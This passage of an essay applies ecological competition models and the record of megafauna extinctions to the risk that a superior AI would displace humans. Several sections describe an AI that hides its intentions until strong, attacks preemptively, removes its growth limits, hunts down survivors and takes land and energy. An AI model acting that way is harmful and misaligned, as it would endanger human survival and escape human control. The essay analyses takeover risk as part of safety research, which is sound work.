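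Song and colleagues' main objection is that in nature almost anything that changes niche overlap also changes the fitness ratio. This matters most for species that are nearly alike. Let two plants differ by a small amount δ in some trait, such as root depth. The fitness ratio generally moves away from 1 in proportion to δ, while overlap falls below 1 only in proportion to δ², which is much smaller. If the ratio is 1 + 0.1δ and the overlap is 1 − δ², then:

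- at δ = 0.05, the ratio is 1.005 and the limit is 1.0025, so one plant excludes the other;
- at δ = 0.2, the ratio is 1.02 and the limit is 1.042, so both persist.

A slight specialization may therefore give the weaker competitor no protection, even though a greater one would. How much specialization is enough depends on the resources involved.

### Good years and bad years

Hutchinson proposed that plankton species coexist because conditions change before any one of them can exclude the others. Barabás and colleagues argue that change alone is not enough. In their example, two species compete for nest sites. Each species has a birth rate b and a death rate m, and its offspring survive only if they find an empty site. If F is the fraction of sites that are empty, the species grows at the rate bF − m, so its population holds steady when F equals m/b. If one species needs half the sites to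 be empty and the other needs 40 percent, the second excludes the first, even if storms empty many sites in one year and few in the next. When the growth rates are suitably scaled, F drops out of the comparison between them, and exclusion proceeds at the same pace in every season.

Changing conditions can help the weaker species if the two respond to them differently. Consider two kinds of tree in a full forest. Each year 10 percent of the trees of each kind die, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. Per adult, the weak species has a quarter as many seedlings as the strong one in wet years, and twice as many in dry years. Wet and dry years alternate. When the weak species is rare, nearly all the seedlings it competes with belong to the strong one, so:

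- In a wet year it keeps 90 percent of its adults and adds a quarter of 10 percent, which leaves it with 92.5 percent of its former numbers.
- In a dry year it keeps 90 percent and adds twice 10 percent, which brings it to 110 percent.

Over two years, the weak species grows by a factor of 0.925 × 1.10 = 1.0175, a gain of 1.75 percent, which is small but enough for it to recover. The strong species would gain 23.5 percent in the same position, so both can recover and persist. If they were annual plants, with every adult dying each year, the weak species would shrink to a quarter of its numbers in a wet year and then double in a dry one, losing half its population every two years.

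Ecologists call this the storage effect, because the long-lived adults seem to store the gains of good years. *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) criticizes that explanation as misleading. In the example both species live equally long, so long life alone favours neither. The weak species recovers because its best years are less crowded when it is rare. Once it becomes common, its own seedlings crowd each other in dry years and the gain disappears. *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* (2022) lists three ingredients:

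1. The species respond differently to the environment.
2. Competition changes with the environment. For a common species, good years are also crowded ones.
3. The effects of environment and competition don't simply add up. For instance, something may protect a rare species from the worst of a bad year that is also a crowded one, as the surviving adult trees do here.

Measurements suggest the storage effect is real but often modest. Barabás and colleagues report that differences in when desert annuals germinate raised each species' invasion growth rate by about 0.06 a year in the Chihuahuan Desert and 0.05 in the Sonoran. Annuals can have a storage effect because many of their seeds stay dormant in the soil. Usinowicz and colleagues compared ten forests and estimated that the effect was about 50 percent stronger in the tropics than in the far north. They assumed that seedlings of different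 species compete strongly in their first year, but the evidence for this is mixed. In preliminary simulations, Barabás and colleagues found that dropping this assumption cut the effect by about half.

The storage effect helps a species that is sometimes much worse than its rival far more than one that is always slightly worse. In the forest, the weak species could produce no seedlings in wet years and still persist if it produced 2.2 times as many as its rival in dry years. If it produced 1 percent fewer than its rival every year, it would slowly die out. Humans facing an AI that did everything a little better under all conditions would be like the species that is always slightly worse.

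### Weak competitors that arrive first

A species can also lose every direct contest and survive by reaching empty places sooner. This is the competition-colonization trade-off, and the standard model describes a landscape of many small sites. Let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of sites that the strong and weak species occupy, c₁ and c₂ the rates at which they colonize, and 1 the rate at which each dies out locally:

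dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − c₁p₁p₂ − p₂

The strong species takes sites from the weak one as easily as it takes empty ones, but it never fills the landscape, because it keeps dying out at some sites and needs time to return. On its own, it leaves a fraction 1/c₁ of the sites empty. A rare weak species then grows at the rate c₂/c₁ − c₁, so it persists only if c₂ is greater than c₁².

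If the strong species' colonization rate, c₁, is 2, it fills half the sites, and the weak species needs a rate above 4 to persist. At a rate of 5, the weak species holds a tenth of all sites. If c₁ is 10, the strong species fills 90 percent of the sites, and the weak one needs a rate above 100. The rate the weak species needs rises with the square of c₁, so this protection weakens quickly as the strong species gets better at expanding.

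The model is hard to test. *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* (Hastings, McCann and Gellner, 2025) proves that for any set of abundances, and any guess about which species beats which, some set of colonization rates produces exactly those abundances. Measuring abundances therefore can't show whether the trade-off is at work or which species is the strongest competitor, since the strongest may be the rarest.

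The trade-off also requires strong competitors to take over occupied sites. According to *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026), such takeovers seem to happen among some seashore animals and grassland plants, but appear negligible in many highly diverse communities, such as tropical forests.

A species can sometimes escape the trade-off that allows competitors to coexist. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, simulated communities of 20 plant species that coexisted because better competitors were slower colonizers. They then gave the tenth-best competitor a steady supply of seed from outside, as gardens and pastures do for some introduced plants. In one community, a small supply eliminated three of the ten weaker species. Doubling the supply eliminated five, and doubling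 it again eliminated seven. The nine better competitors were unaffected. The losses took many generations, so a community could look intact long after the outside supply began. In Florida, stormwater carries seeds of Mexican petunia, a garden plant, into floodplain forests, where the plant forms dense stands that displace native species.

Technology that made an AI better at holding land might also make it better at reaching new places, in which case it would never face the trade-off between the two. A plant has to divide limited energy between roots and seeds. An AI also has limited resources at any one time, but it could build more machines for both jobs.

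### What field and laboratory studies support

Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026), in *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, found 84 studies that had applied Chesson's theory to real communities, including some in laboratories. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, and 24 tried to measure how much specific mechanisms contributed to invasion growth rates. A mechanism counted as helping a species if it raised that species' rate.

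| Mechanism | Share of cases in which it helped | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Storage effect from changes over time | 69 percent | 49 to 84 percent |
| All mechanisms that work without changing conditions, combined | 79 percent | 62 to 90 percent |
| Relative nonlinearity | 49 percent | 33 to 65 percent |

Under relative nonlinearity, some species do better when a limiting resource, such as water, varies a lot, and others do better when it stays nearly constant. This mechanism was as likely to hurt as to help. Adler and colleagues conclude that there is solid evidence for the other two mechanisms. That seems slightly too strong for the storage effect, because the interval just includes 50 percent, the result expected if it had no effect. In 11 cases, the storage effect was large enough to determine whether a species could recover, and it helped in nine of them.

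The second category is the strongest result but also the least specific. It combines differences in resource use, natural enemies and everything else that doesn't depend on fluctuations, including the species' overall advantages and disadvantages. Only two studies measured the role of natural enemies separately, and none measured trade-offs in resource use. Nearly half of the studies were of grassland or similar plants, most of them annuals. Adler and colleagues say they have learned less than some of them hoped to 25 years ago.

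Most of these estimates come from models that nobody has tested on independent data. Of the 64 studies that fitted a model, 49 reported no validation, nine checked the model against the data used to build it, and six used independent data. Adler and colleagues give an example from their own work. When Chu and Adler modelled the grasslands, a statistical criterion favoured a simpler model, in which competition did not vary from year to year. They later realized that this model could not produce a storage effect, even if one existed in the grasslands.

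Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, ran one of the few tests of the theory over many generations. He kept a fruit fly from cool highlands in small vials, raised the temperature over ten generations, and added a more heat-tolerant lowland species to half of the vials. The highland flies died out sooner with the competitor present. On average this happened at about the temperature at which the theory predicted that coexistence would break down, but predictions for individual populations were imprecise. Terry fitted his model to counts from the same experiment, so he tested whether changes from one generation to the next could predict eventual extinction, not whether the model would work elsewhere.

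Another reason for caution in applying these results to a new competitor is that field studies usually cover species that already live together. Species that a stronger competitor eliminated long ago are missing, so the percentages don't measure the chance that a weaker species survives when a stronger one arrives.

Being very different from a competitor does not reliably protect a species either. Several studies in the review compared close and distant relatives, and many found that evolutionary distance was more closely related to fitness differences than to niche differences. Distant relatives were often unequal competitors, yet their niches overlapped almost as much as those of close relatives. An AI would differ from humans more than any two plants differ from each other, but some of those differences would help it get the land and energy that humans also use.

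### When the invasion test gives the wrong answer

The invasion test can also be wrong about a population whose members need one another. Many animals do worse when they are rare, because they can't find mates or defend themselves as a group. Biologists call this an Allee effect. Barabás and colleagues give an example with two such species, each of which would reach a density of 2 on its own. Together they can persist at about 1.86 each, but if either falls below 0.5, it dies out. Both species fail the test because neither can recover from low numbers, yet they can coexist indefinitely if nothing reduces them that far.

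Chance can also eliminate a weak species. The equations treat populations as continuous quantities, so a weak species that settles at 0.22 stays there forever. If 0.22 stands for 22 animals, a few bad years could kill them all. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, study how random births and deaths can end a coexistence that the equations treat as stable. Species with largely separate niches tend to form lasting mixtures, but when species compete for the same niche, one tends to die out quickly.

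With more than two species, a species can pass the test against each competitor separately and still die out. Suppose two strong species don't affect each other, and each has an effect of 0.6 on a weak one. The weak species could live with either one, but their combined effect is 1.2, so it dies out. Barabás and colleagues describe a similar case in which each of three species limits itself more than it limits either of the others, but they still can't all coexist.

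Allee effects may matter most for humans. A few thousand people could perhaps survive by farming or foraging, but they could not make antibiotics or run a power grid, and they would have little chance of regaining lost land from an AI. If so, human survival would depend more on never falling to low numbers than on being able to recover from them.

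## What changes when the stronger competitor can plan

An AI could decide whether to reduce humans to low numbers, but the Lotka-Volterra equations don't model such decisions. In these equations, the strong species has a fixed effect on the weak one, a₂₁, and stops growing at a fixed population size, 1/a₁₁. An agent that plans can change both. It can attack its rival, learn to use new resources, remove the limits on its own growth, or hold back.

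### Attacking a rival

Ecologists distinguish exploitation (using up what a competitor needs) from interference (harming it directly). The coefficients in the equations combine the two, but *Modeling species co-occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* separates them. In the earlier example, a₂₁ was 0.8. Suppose 0.5 of that comes from resource use and 0.3 from fighting. If the damage from fighting doubles, a₂₁ rises to 1.1 and the weak species dies out, even though the two species share no more resources than before. Having different needs would therefore not protect humans from an AI that had some other reason to attack.

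Strong interference is not rare in nature. *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs* describes a study of 193 interactions among plant-eating insects. In about 60 percent of them, interference between species was at least as strong as interference within a species.

A fixed coefficient also implies that each member of the weak species faces the same danger no matter how many of them remain. An agent trying to eliminate a rival would not ease off in this way. Hold the strong species at a population of 1, so that the weak one settles at 0.20, and suppose the weak one could grow at 5 percent a year with plenty of room. Now add some killing:

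- If the strong species kills 0.3 percent of the remaining population each year, the weak species declines to 0.14 and stays there.
- If it kills the same number every year, equal to 0.3 percent of the original population, the weak species dies out after about 1,000 years.

The two policies cause the same losses at first. Under the second, each survivor's risk rises as the population shrinks, so the weak species never gets the benefit of being rare that the invasion test measures.

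Killing also makes the weak species' recovery depend on its growth rate, r₂, so slow breeders die out first. If hunters kill a fixed fraction h of the species each year, it recovers only if r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁) is greater than h. When a₂₁/a₁₁ is 0.8, a species that could grow at 5 percent a year can withstand annual losses of up to 1 percent, while one that could grow at 50 percent can withstand up to 10 percent.

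A planner can also attack before its rival does any harm, so being harmless today is a poor defence against it. When a₁₂ is 0.001, the weak species reduces the strong one's population by about 0.02 percent, which would hardly justify a fight. But the AI in the earlier argument would be responding to the risk that humans might later build a second superintelligence.

If both sides interfere with each other strongly enough, neither can increase from low numbers, and the one established first wins. Humans are already established, but this helps them only if they keep AI systems from multiplying while there are few of them. Instead, people are building these systems and supplying them with electricity and computers. A system that planned ahead could avoid provoking anyone until it was strong enough to win.

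### Rivals that are also food

Ecologists call it intraguild predation when one species eats another that uses the same resources. A wolf that eats a coyote gets a meal and leaves more deer for itself. According to *Reciprocal intraguild predation and predator coexistence*, in the usual models both species can persist only if the prey is better at competing for the shared resource, because otherwise it loses the competition and is also eaten.

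Even when the prey is the better competitor, both species persist only where the food they share is neither too scarce nor too plentiful. If it is too scarce, the prey leaves too little for the predator. Plentiful food supports so many predators that they eliminate the prey, so adding food can harm the weaker side.

The outcome may also depend on which species is established first. *The Dynamics of the Schoener-Polis-Holt Model of Intra-Guild Predation* (Ruggieri and Schreiber, 2005) shows that one standard model can produce stable coexistence, the extinction of either or both species, or the exclusion of whichever species arrives second.

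These models predict exclusion more often than field biologists find it. *Alternative prey and the dynamics of intraguild predation* (Holt and Huxel, 2007) points out that many natural systems of this kind persist, and that simple models leave out the predator's other prey. The predator's choices may matter too. *Adaptive and variable intraguild predators facilitate local coexistence* cites theoretical work in which a predator that picks the most rewarding prey makes coexistence easier, because it stops hunting its rival when the rival becomes too rare to be worth the search.

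This is probably the closest that ecological models come to a competitor that chooses, but it offers humans little reassurance. The predator spares its rival because it hunts for food, and an AI would gain almost nothing from the material in human bodies. All the people on Earth weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of the weight of steel the world produces in a year. An AI that killed people would more likely do so to remove a threat or clear land, and an agent that kills to remove a threat has a reason to keep searching for the last survivors. Biologists call killing a competitor without eating it interspecific killing, which *Influence of competition and intraguild predation between two candidate biocontrol parasitoids* classes as an extreme form of interference.

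### Learning to use what is left over

Many weaker animals live on what stronger ones cannot use. According to *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species*, dominant species take the preferred resources, but subordinate species can still use those that dominant species could not live on and so have no reason to defend. This arrangement can last a long time among birds because their bodies and habits change slowly.

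A planner can change which resources it uses much faster than its body can evolve. People cannot digest grass, so early hunters competed very little with wild cattle for food. Once people kept livestock, they needed grass for their animals. Human digestion had not changed, but wild grazers now shared their main food with a much stronger competitor, which raised a₂₁ in the equations. The extra food also allowed more people to live on the same land, which lowered a₁₁. Both changes are bad for the weaker side.

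New technology can also reduce overlap, as when people who switch from firewood to gas stop cutting trees for fuel. It is hard to predict whether an AI's inventions would make its needs overlap more or less with those of humans. Any measurement of niche overlap would apply only to the technology in use at the time.

### Removing the limits on growth

Any harmful effect, however small, can cause exclusion if the population causing it can grow large enough. Suppose a₂₁, the strong species' effect on the weak one, is 0.01. While a₁₁ is 1, the strong species barely affects the weak one. But if the strong species finds ways around crowding, disease and hunger until a₁₁ falls below 0.01, its population rises above 100 and the weak species dies out.

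Real growth always stops somewhere, because the Earth receives limited sunlight and machines must shed heat. But these limits might stop an AI's growth only long after the planet had become too hot, or too covered in equipment, for people to live on.

### Restraint

The only change that helps the weaker species is restraint by the stronger one. The weaker species can recover if the stronger one keeps its population below 1/a₂₁. When a₂₁ is 1.2, the stronger species has to limit its population to 0.83 instead of 1, a reduction of 17 percent. When a₂₁ is 12, the reduction is 92 percent.

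The strong species can give up much less by setting land aside. If it stays out of 5 percent of the territory, the weak species can live there at about 5 percent of the population it would have alone. The strong species loses roughly the same amount whether a₂₁ is 1.2 or 12, as long as the harm does not spread across the boundary. A reserve for humans would need a tolerable climate and clean air, which the AI could provide only by also limiting what it did elsewhere.

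Chesson's inequality can still describe any coexistence that results, but it can no longer predict coexistence from earlier measurements, because niche overlap and the fitness ratio now depend on what the stronger competitor decides to do. Predictions have to be based on that competitor's goals and on the drawbacks and risks of the actions open to it.

### What happened to the largest animals

Humans are the best-documented example of a competitor that plans. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, as humans spread across the world, most of the largest land animals died out. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 of these survived to the year 1000, including three elephants, four rhinoceroses and the common hippopotamus. Very few plants or small animals died out in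 the same period, except on islands. The large animals died out at very different times in different places.

| Region | Main period of losses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | In Australia, all land species of 50 kg or more |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | All relatives of elephants, all ground sloths, all horses |
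| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Elephant birds |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Moas |
| Africa and southern Asia | Spread over a much longer time | Fewer species, but at least one elephant in each |

Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions. Earlier ice ages were as severe as the last one but did not selectively kill large animals, and relatives of the elephant had lived in North America for 16 million years before they vanished. Where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were lighter in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer.

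Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reached the opposite conclusion for North America. They roughly estimated how many people and large animals were alive in each period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and repeated the analysis for many possible sequences of dates to allow for dating errors. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but animal numbers did fall when the temperatures recorded in Greenland ice fell.

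*Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018), an earlier study of the same data, linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Critics objected that no accurate measures of these populations exist for the period. That objection seems strong, because dated bones are a crude substitute for a census. A few hunters could also wipe out a slow-breeding species even if the sizes of the two populations were not closely related over time.

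Genetic evidence avoids some of these problems. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals to estimate how their populations had changed. They fitted a model of climate effects to the period before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later changes. The model did well at first but failed badly for the last 50,000 years, when most species declined steeply. Of the 32 models they compared, the best used only human arrival.

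Bergman and colleagues estimate that the abundance and total weight of large wild mammals fell by 92 to 95 percent over those 50,000 years. Their result is not fully independent of the review, since Svenning worked on both. He also co-wrote *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014), which compared losses country by country and tied their severity to human history. A separate team simulated about 2,000 mammal species in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a harsh climate made conditions worse, but the spread of humans was crucial to the extinctions.

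Human pressure was probably the main cause in most places, although the evidence for hunting in particular is uneven. Archaeologists have found many kill sites in the Americas and Eurasia but none in Australia. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examined a cut bone from Mammoth Cave that researchers had taken as evidence of butchery, and found that someone had probably cut it after it had dried out or fossilized.

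### Thousands of years of false safety

People and large animals often lived in the same places for a long time before the animals disappeared. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates from 659 dated fossils that large animals vanished across the continent about 13,500 years after people arrived. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* reports that people were foraging in the north of the island more than 4,000 years ago, but that populations of large animals in the wetter regions collapsed only about 1,000 years ago.

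Some of these animals may have been declining slowly all along, like the weak species that took 1,000 years to disappear. Others may have been safe until people became more numerous or acquired better tools. An observer would have struggled to tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, a long peace with advanced AI would not show that the peace was stable, particularly if the AI was becoming more capable.

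Slow breeding helps explain why the largest animals suffered most. Hunters' varied diets probably made matters worse. A predator that depends on one kind of prey goes hungry when that prey becomes rare, and its own numbers fall. People could live on deer, fish and plants when mammoths became rare, so they could keep killing the occasional mammoth until none were left, even if they never intended to wipe them out.

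### The present balance

Wild mammals now make up about 5 percent of the total weight of mammals, humans 36 percent, and livestock and pets 59 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The wild share is the least certain, because researchers had population figures for only about 6 percent of wild land species and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Our World in Data still judges it to be far below 10 percent.

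Much of the change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the human and domesticated total has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals declined even though people greatly increased the supply of food with fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer and better crops.

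The human share of plant growth is much smaller. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, start with the plant growth the world's land would produce each year if nobody used it. They add up what people harvest or destroy in harvesting, and the growth lost because land has become fields, pastures or cities. In 2020 the total was 19 percent of potential growth. The figure depends on a model of vegetation that nobody can fully check, because little land is free of human influence.

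Farmers raised plant growth on cropland about 10 percent above its natural level, but they harvested so much that other species got 68 percent less than the land would have provided without people. An AI might similarly make the Earth far more productive by its own standards and leave less for everyone else.

A stronger side can therefore displace most of its large competitors while using only about a fifth of the basic resource. The effect depends on which fifth it takes and what else it does. People have taken much of the most fertile land, and they also hunt on land they do not farm. According to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*, people in that region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, and hunting at this rate is likely to be unsustainable for large and medium-sized land mammals.

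Most species still exist. *Circling the drain* reports that biologists have recorded slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. That is about 1 percent of the roughly 70,000 known vertebrate species, or about 19 extinctions per million species per year. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the natural background rate at 0.1 to 1 per million species per year and the current rate at 100 to 1,000 times that. The recorded vertebrate extinctions give a lower rate, about 19 to 190 times the background rate, but many extinctions go unrecorded. More extinctions may follow, since conservation biologists class about 47 percent of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more as threatened.

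### Why some species do well beside people

Rats and crows eat what people throw away, so a larger city supports more of them, and a₂₁ may even be negative. Rats also breed fast enough to replace heavy losses. People have tried to get rid of them for centuries, but in most cities the effort costs more than the result is worth. On many islands, however, conservationists have used poison bait to kill every rat. City rats are safe only while exterminating them remains expensive, and an AI with better technology might be able to do it for much less.

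Deer and wild boar have benefited from human actions that weren't meant to help them. Scientific American reports that white-tailed deer have the greatest total weight of any wild land mammal, and that wild boar have gained from the displacement of wolves. Removing a predator or rival can help a bystander, but humans could hardly count on an AI to help them unintentionally in this way.

Cattle survive because they are useful to people. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, while the world's cattle now weigh more in total than its people. By the ecological definition, cattle coexist with people very successfully, yet people decide when cattle breed and die. Animals can also stop being useful, as many working horses did when engines replaced them.

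Some species survive because people choose to protect them. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's bison and beaver populations have each grown by more than 16,000 percent since the early 1960s, and its wolf population by more than 1,800 percent. They attribute the recoveries to greater tolerance. Wildlife managers in the western United States have gone further, shooting barred owls, an invasive competitor, to help the northern spotted owl survive. Protection works even for species that would lose any contest with people, but it lasts only as long as people want it to. The recovery of large carnivores and deer has already led to calls for strict population control.

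### How far the human record applies to AI

Humans would resemble elephants more than rats, because they are large, breed slowly and need a great deal of land. The record suggests that such animals are in danger from a much more capable competitor even if it does not want to exterminate them.

The loss of habitat to farming is a closer comparison than prehistoric hunting, because people hunted mammoths and ground sloths for food, and an AI would not need people as food. An AI that covered farmland with solar panels would affect people much as a wheat field affects the animals that used to graze there.

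In other ways, the record of how humans treat other species probably makes the weaker side's position look better than it would be with a powerful AI. People need fertile soil, breathable air and a fairly stable climate, so even selfish people have reasons to preserve much of what other species need, while an AI that ran on electricity might not. Many people also care about wild animals for their own sake, so the recovery of the European bison is weak evidence of what an indifferent agent would do. No single person or government has ever controlled what humanity does to other species, but a single AI, or many copies with the same goal, could carry out one plan everywhere at once.

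The most important difference in humanity's favour is that the weaker side can plan too. A mammoth could not bargain with a hunter for its life, credibly threaten retaliation, or influence what the hunter wanted. People have some influence over the goals of AI systems because they build and train them, but they have to use it before those systems become the stronger side.

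## When the two sides need different resources

An indifferent AI would have less reason to disturb people if it relied on resources they didn't need. The Lotka-Volterra equations can't be used to work out how different two competitors' needs must be for the weaker one to be safe, because they include how much the competitors harm each other but not what they consume.

### From diets to competition

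Robert MacArthur's consumer-resource model, from the 1960s, keeps track of the food as well as the animals that eat it. A simplified version has two species and two foods, seeds (R₁) and leaves (R₂):

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(cᵢ₁R₁ + cᵢ₂R₂ − mᵢ)

dRₖ/dt = Rₖ(1 − Rₖ − c₁ₖN₁ − c₂ₖN₂)

Each R is the amount of a food, as a fraction of the level it reaches when nothing eats it. Each c is the rate at which a species eats a food, and m is the intake an animal needs for its species' population to stay constant.

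Suppose the strong species eats seeds at a rate of 0.8 and leaves at 0.2, the weak species eats seeds at 0.2 and leaves at 0.4, and both need an intake of 0.3. On its own, the strong species reduces the seeds to 18 percent of their natural level, but the leaves only to 79 percent. A few animals of the weak species would then have an intake of 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 they need, so the weak species can recover.

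If the strong species learns to eat leaves at a rate of 0.5, niche overlap rises from 0.65 to 0.85. The strong species then reduces the seeds to 10 percent and the leaves to 44 percent. The weak species' intake falls to 0.20, and it dies out.

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives the competition coefficients from these eating rates. Two species compete over a food in proportion to the product of the rates at which they eat it, so niche overlap measures how similar their diets are. In the full model, a food adds more to competition if it is rich in energy, abundant, or slow to grow back.

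### The lowest level a species can live on

The ecologist David Tilman built his theory of competition around R*, the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain its population. If a single resource limits two species, the one with the lower R* wins, because it reduces the resource to a level too low for the other to survive.

In MacArthur's model with one food, a species' R* is m/c, the amount it needs divided by the rate at which it eats. A species that eats at a rate of 0.8 and needs 0.3 has an R* of 0.375. A species that eats at half that rate but needs only 0.1 has an R* of 0.25, so it wins even though it eats more slowly. Computers might have a very low R*. An AI can switch machines off during a shortage and start them again later, which people can't do with their bodies.

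*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 percent of tests supported Tilman's predictions. Most of the tests used grassland plants or phytoplankton, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*.

With two resources, both species can persist if three conditions hold:

1. A different resource limits each species.
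2. Each species draws down most the resource that limits it most.
3. The environment supplies the two resources in a ratio that doesn't favour one species too heavily.

Because of the second condition, each species limits its own growth more than its competitor's. If each species mainly used up the resource the other was short of, whichever was established first could keep the other out.

In *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, Zhang and Becks (2025) measured how often real species meet the first two conditions. They grew 12 species of freshwater algae separately, at 12 concentrations each of nitrate, ammonium and phosphorus, and fitted a consumer-resource model to the results. The model predicted the make-up of 960 mixed cultures with an average accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 54 percent for random shuffling.

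Of the 66 possible pairs of species, 20 met the first condition when the two resources were nitrate and phosphorus, but only 8 met both conditions. Algae need both nutrients and often consume less of the one they are short of, which is the opposite of what the second condition requires. When the resources were nitrate and ammonium, which can largely replace each other, 15 pairs met both conditions. These counts come from the fitted model because the mixed cultures ran for only 12 days, which was too short to see every exclusion.

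Most human needs can't substitute for one another, just as nitrate can't substitute for phosphorus. Extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water, and neither makes up for a lack of breathable air. An AI could exclude people by pushing just one of these below the level they need, however much it left of the others.

### Using up a resource and needing it

Letten, Ke and Fukami (2017), in *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory*, connected this approach to Chesson's niche overlap and fitness ratio. They changed three parts of a general consumer-resource model, one at a time:

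- The ratio in which the environment supplies the resources. Changing it mainly altered the fitness ratio.
- How similar the two species are in what they use up. Greater similarity increased niche overlap and made coexistence harder.
- How similar they are in what they need. Greater similarity increased niche overlap too, but it also made the species more equal in fitness. *Can coexistence theories coexist?* (2016), a blog post about the study, explains that the two effects roughly cancel.

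What an AI uses up matters more to humans than what it needs. An AI would not need wheat, but its solar panels on a wheat field would use up the light that the wheat needs.

### How much the needs of AI and humans overlap

| Resource | Could an AI do without it? | Could humans do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Yes, but probably not eight billion of them |
| Land | Only if it moved its equipment to the sea or into space | No |
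| Fresh water | Mostly, with other ways of cooling computers and generating power | No |
| Metals | Probably not | Yes, but in much smaller numbers |
| A temperate biosphere | Probably, once it can maintain its own equipment | No |

AI's present share of these resources is small. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7 percent of world use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh for that year. A United Nations University report, summarized in Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*, attributes about a fifth of data centres' electricity to AI, which would be roughly 0.3 percent of world use.

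Estimates of water use vary far more, mainly because some count only the water that cools the computers and others also count the water that power plants use. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* gives 222 billion litres for direct cooling in 2025, while the UN figure is 4.5 trillion, about 20 times as much. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, found that differences in method alone could change an estimate for the United States about 24-fold. Even 4.5 trillion litres is about 0.1 percent of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers each year.

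Land use is smaller still. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) projects that the land footprint of data centres will exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030, about 0.01 percent of the world's land.

The overlap is already considerable in some places, though these averages don't show it. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 403 very large data centres used about 1.8 percent of US electricity. In at least four states, such centres take 10 percent or more of the electricity sold, according to *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026). Two-thirds of new US data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already short of water, according to *Water & Data Centers* (Water Foundation, 2026).

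AI's small share of electricity use today is also weak evidence that its share will stay small. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would equal the world's present electricity consumption in about 14 years. The IEA expects slower growth, with use by these centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. At that pace it would take about 26 years. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections might slow growth further. For now people decide how many data centres to build, but an AI that had become the stronger side could make that decision itself.

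### The claim that space is big enough for both

Some people expect a powerful AI to leave Earth alone because far more energy and matter are available elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler, and it is also common among effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development.

Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He grants that Earth receives almost none of the Sun's light. Its share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. With r as Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d as its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km), that comes to:

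πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell. The shell would give off the energy it absorbed as infrared light, which plants can't grow on. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap in the shell and give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Similarly, an agent that doesn't care whether life on Earth survives has no reason to give up even this small amount of energy.

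Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system would hardly matter if an AI did care about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to power the bodies of everyone alive. Growing their food would take much more sunlight than that, but the total would still be a small part of the light that reaches Earth.
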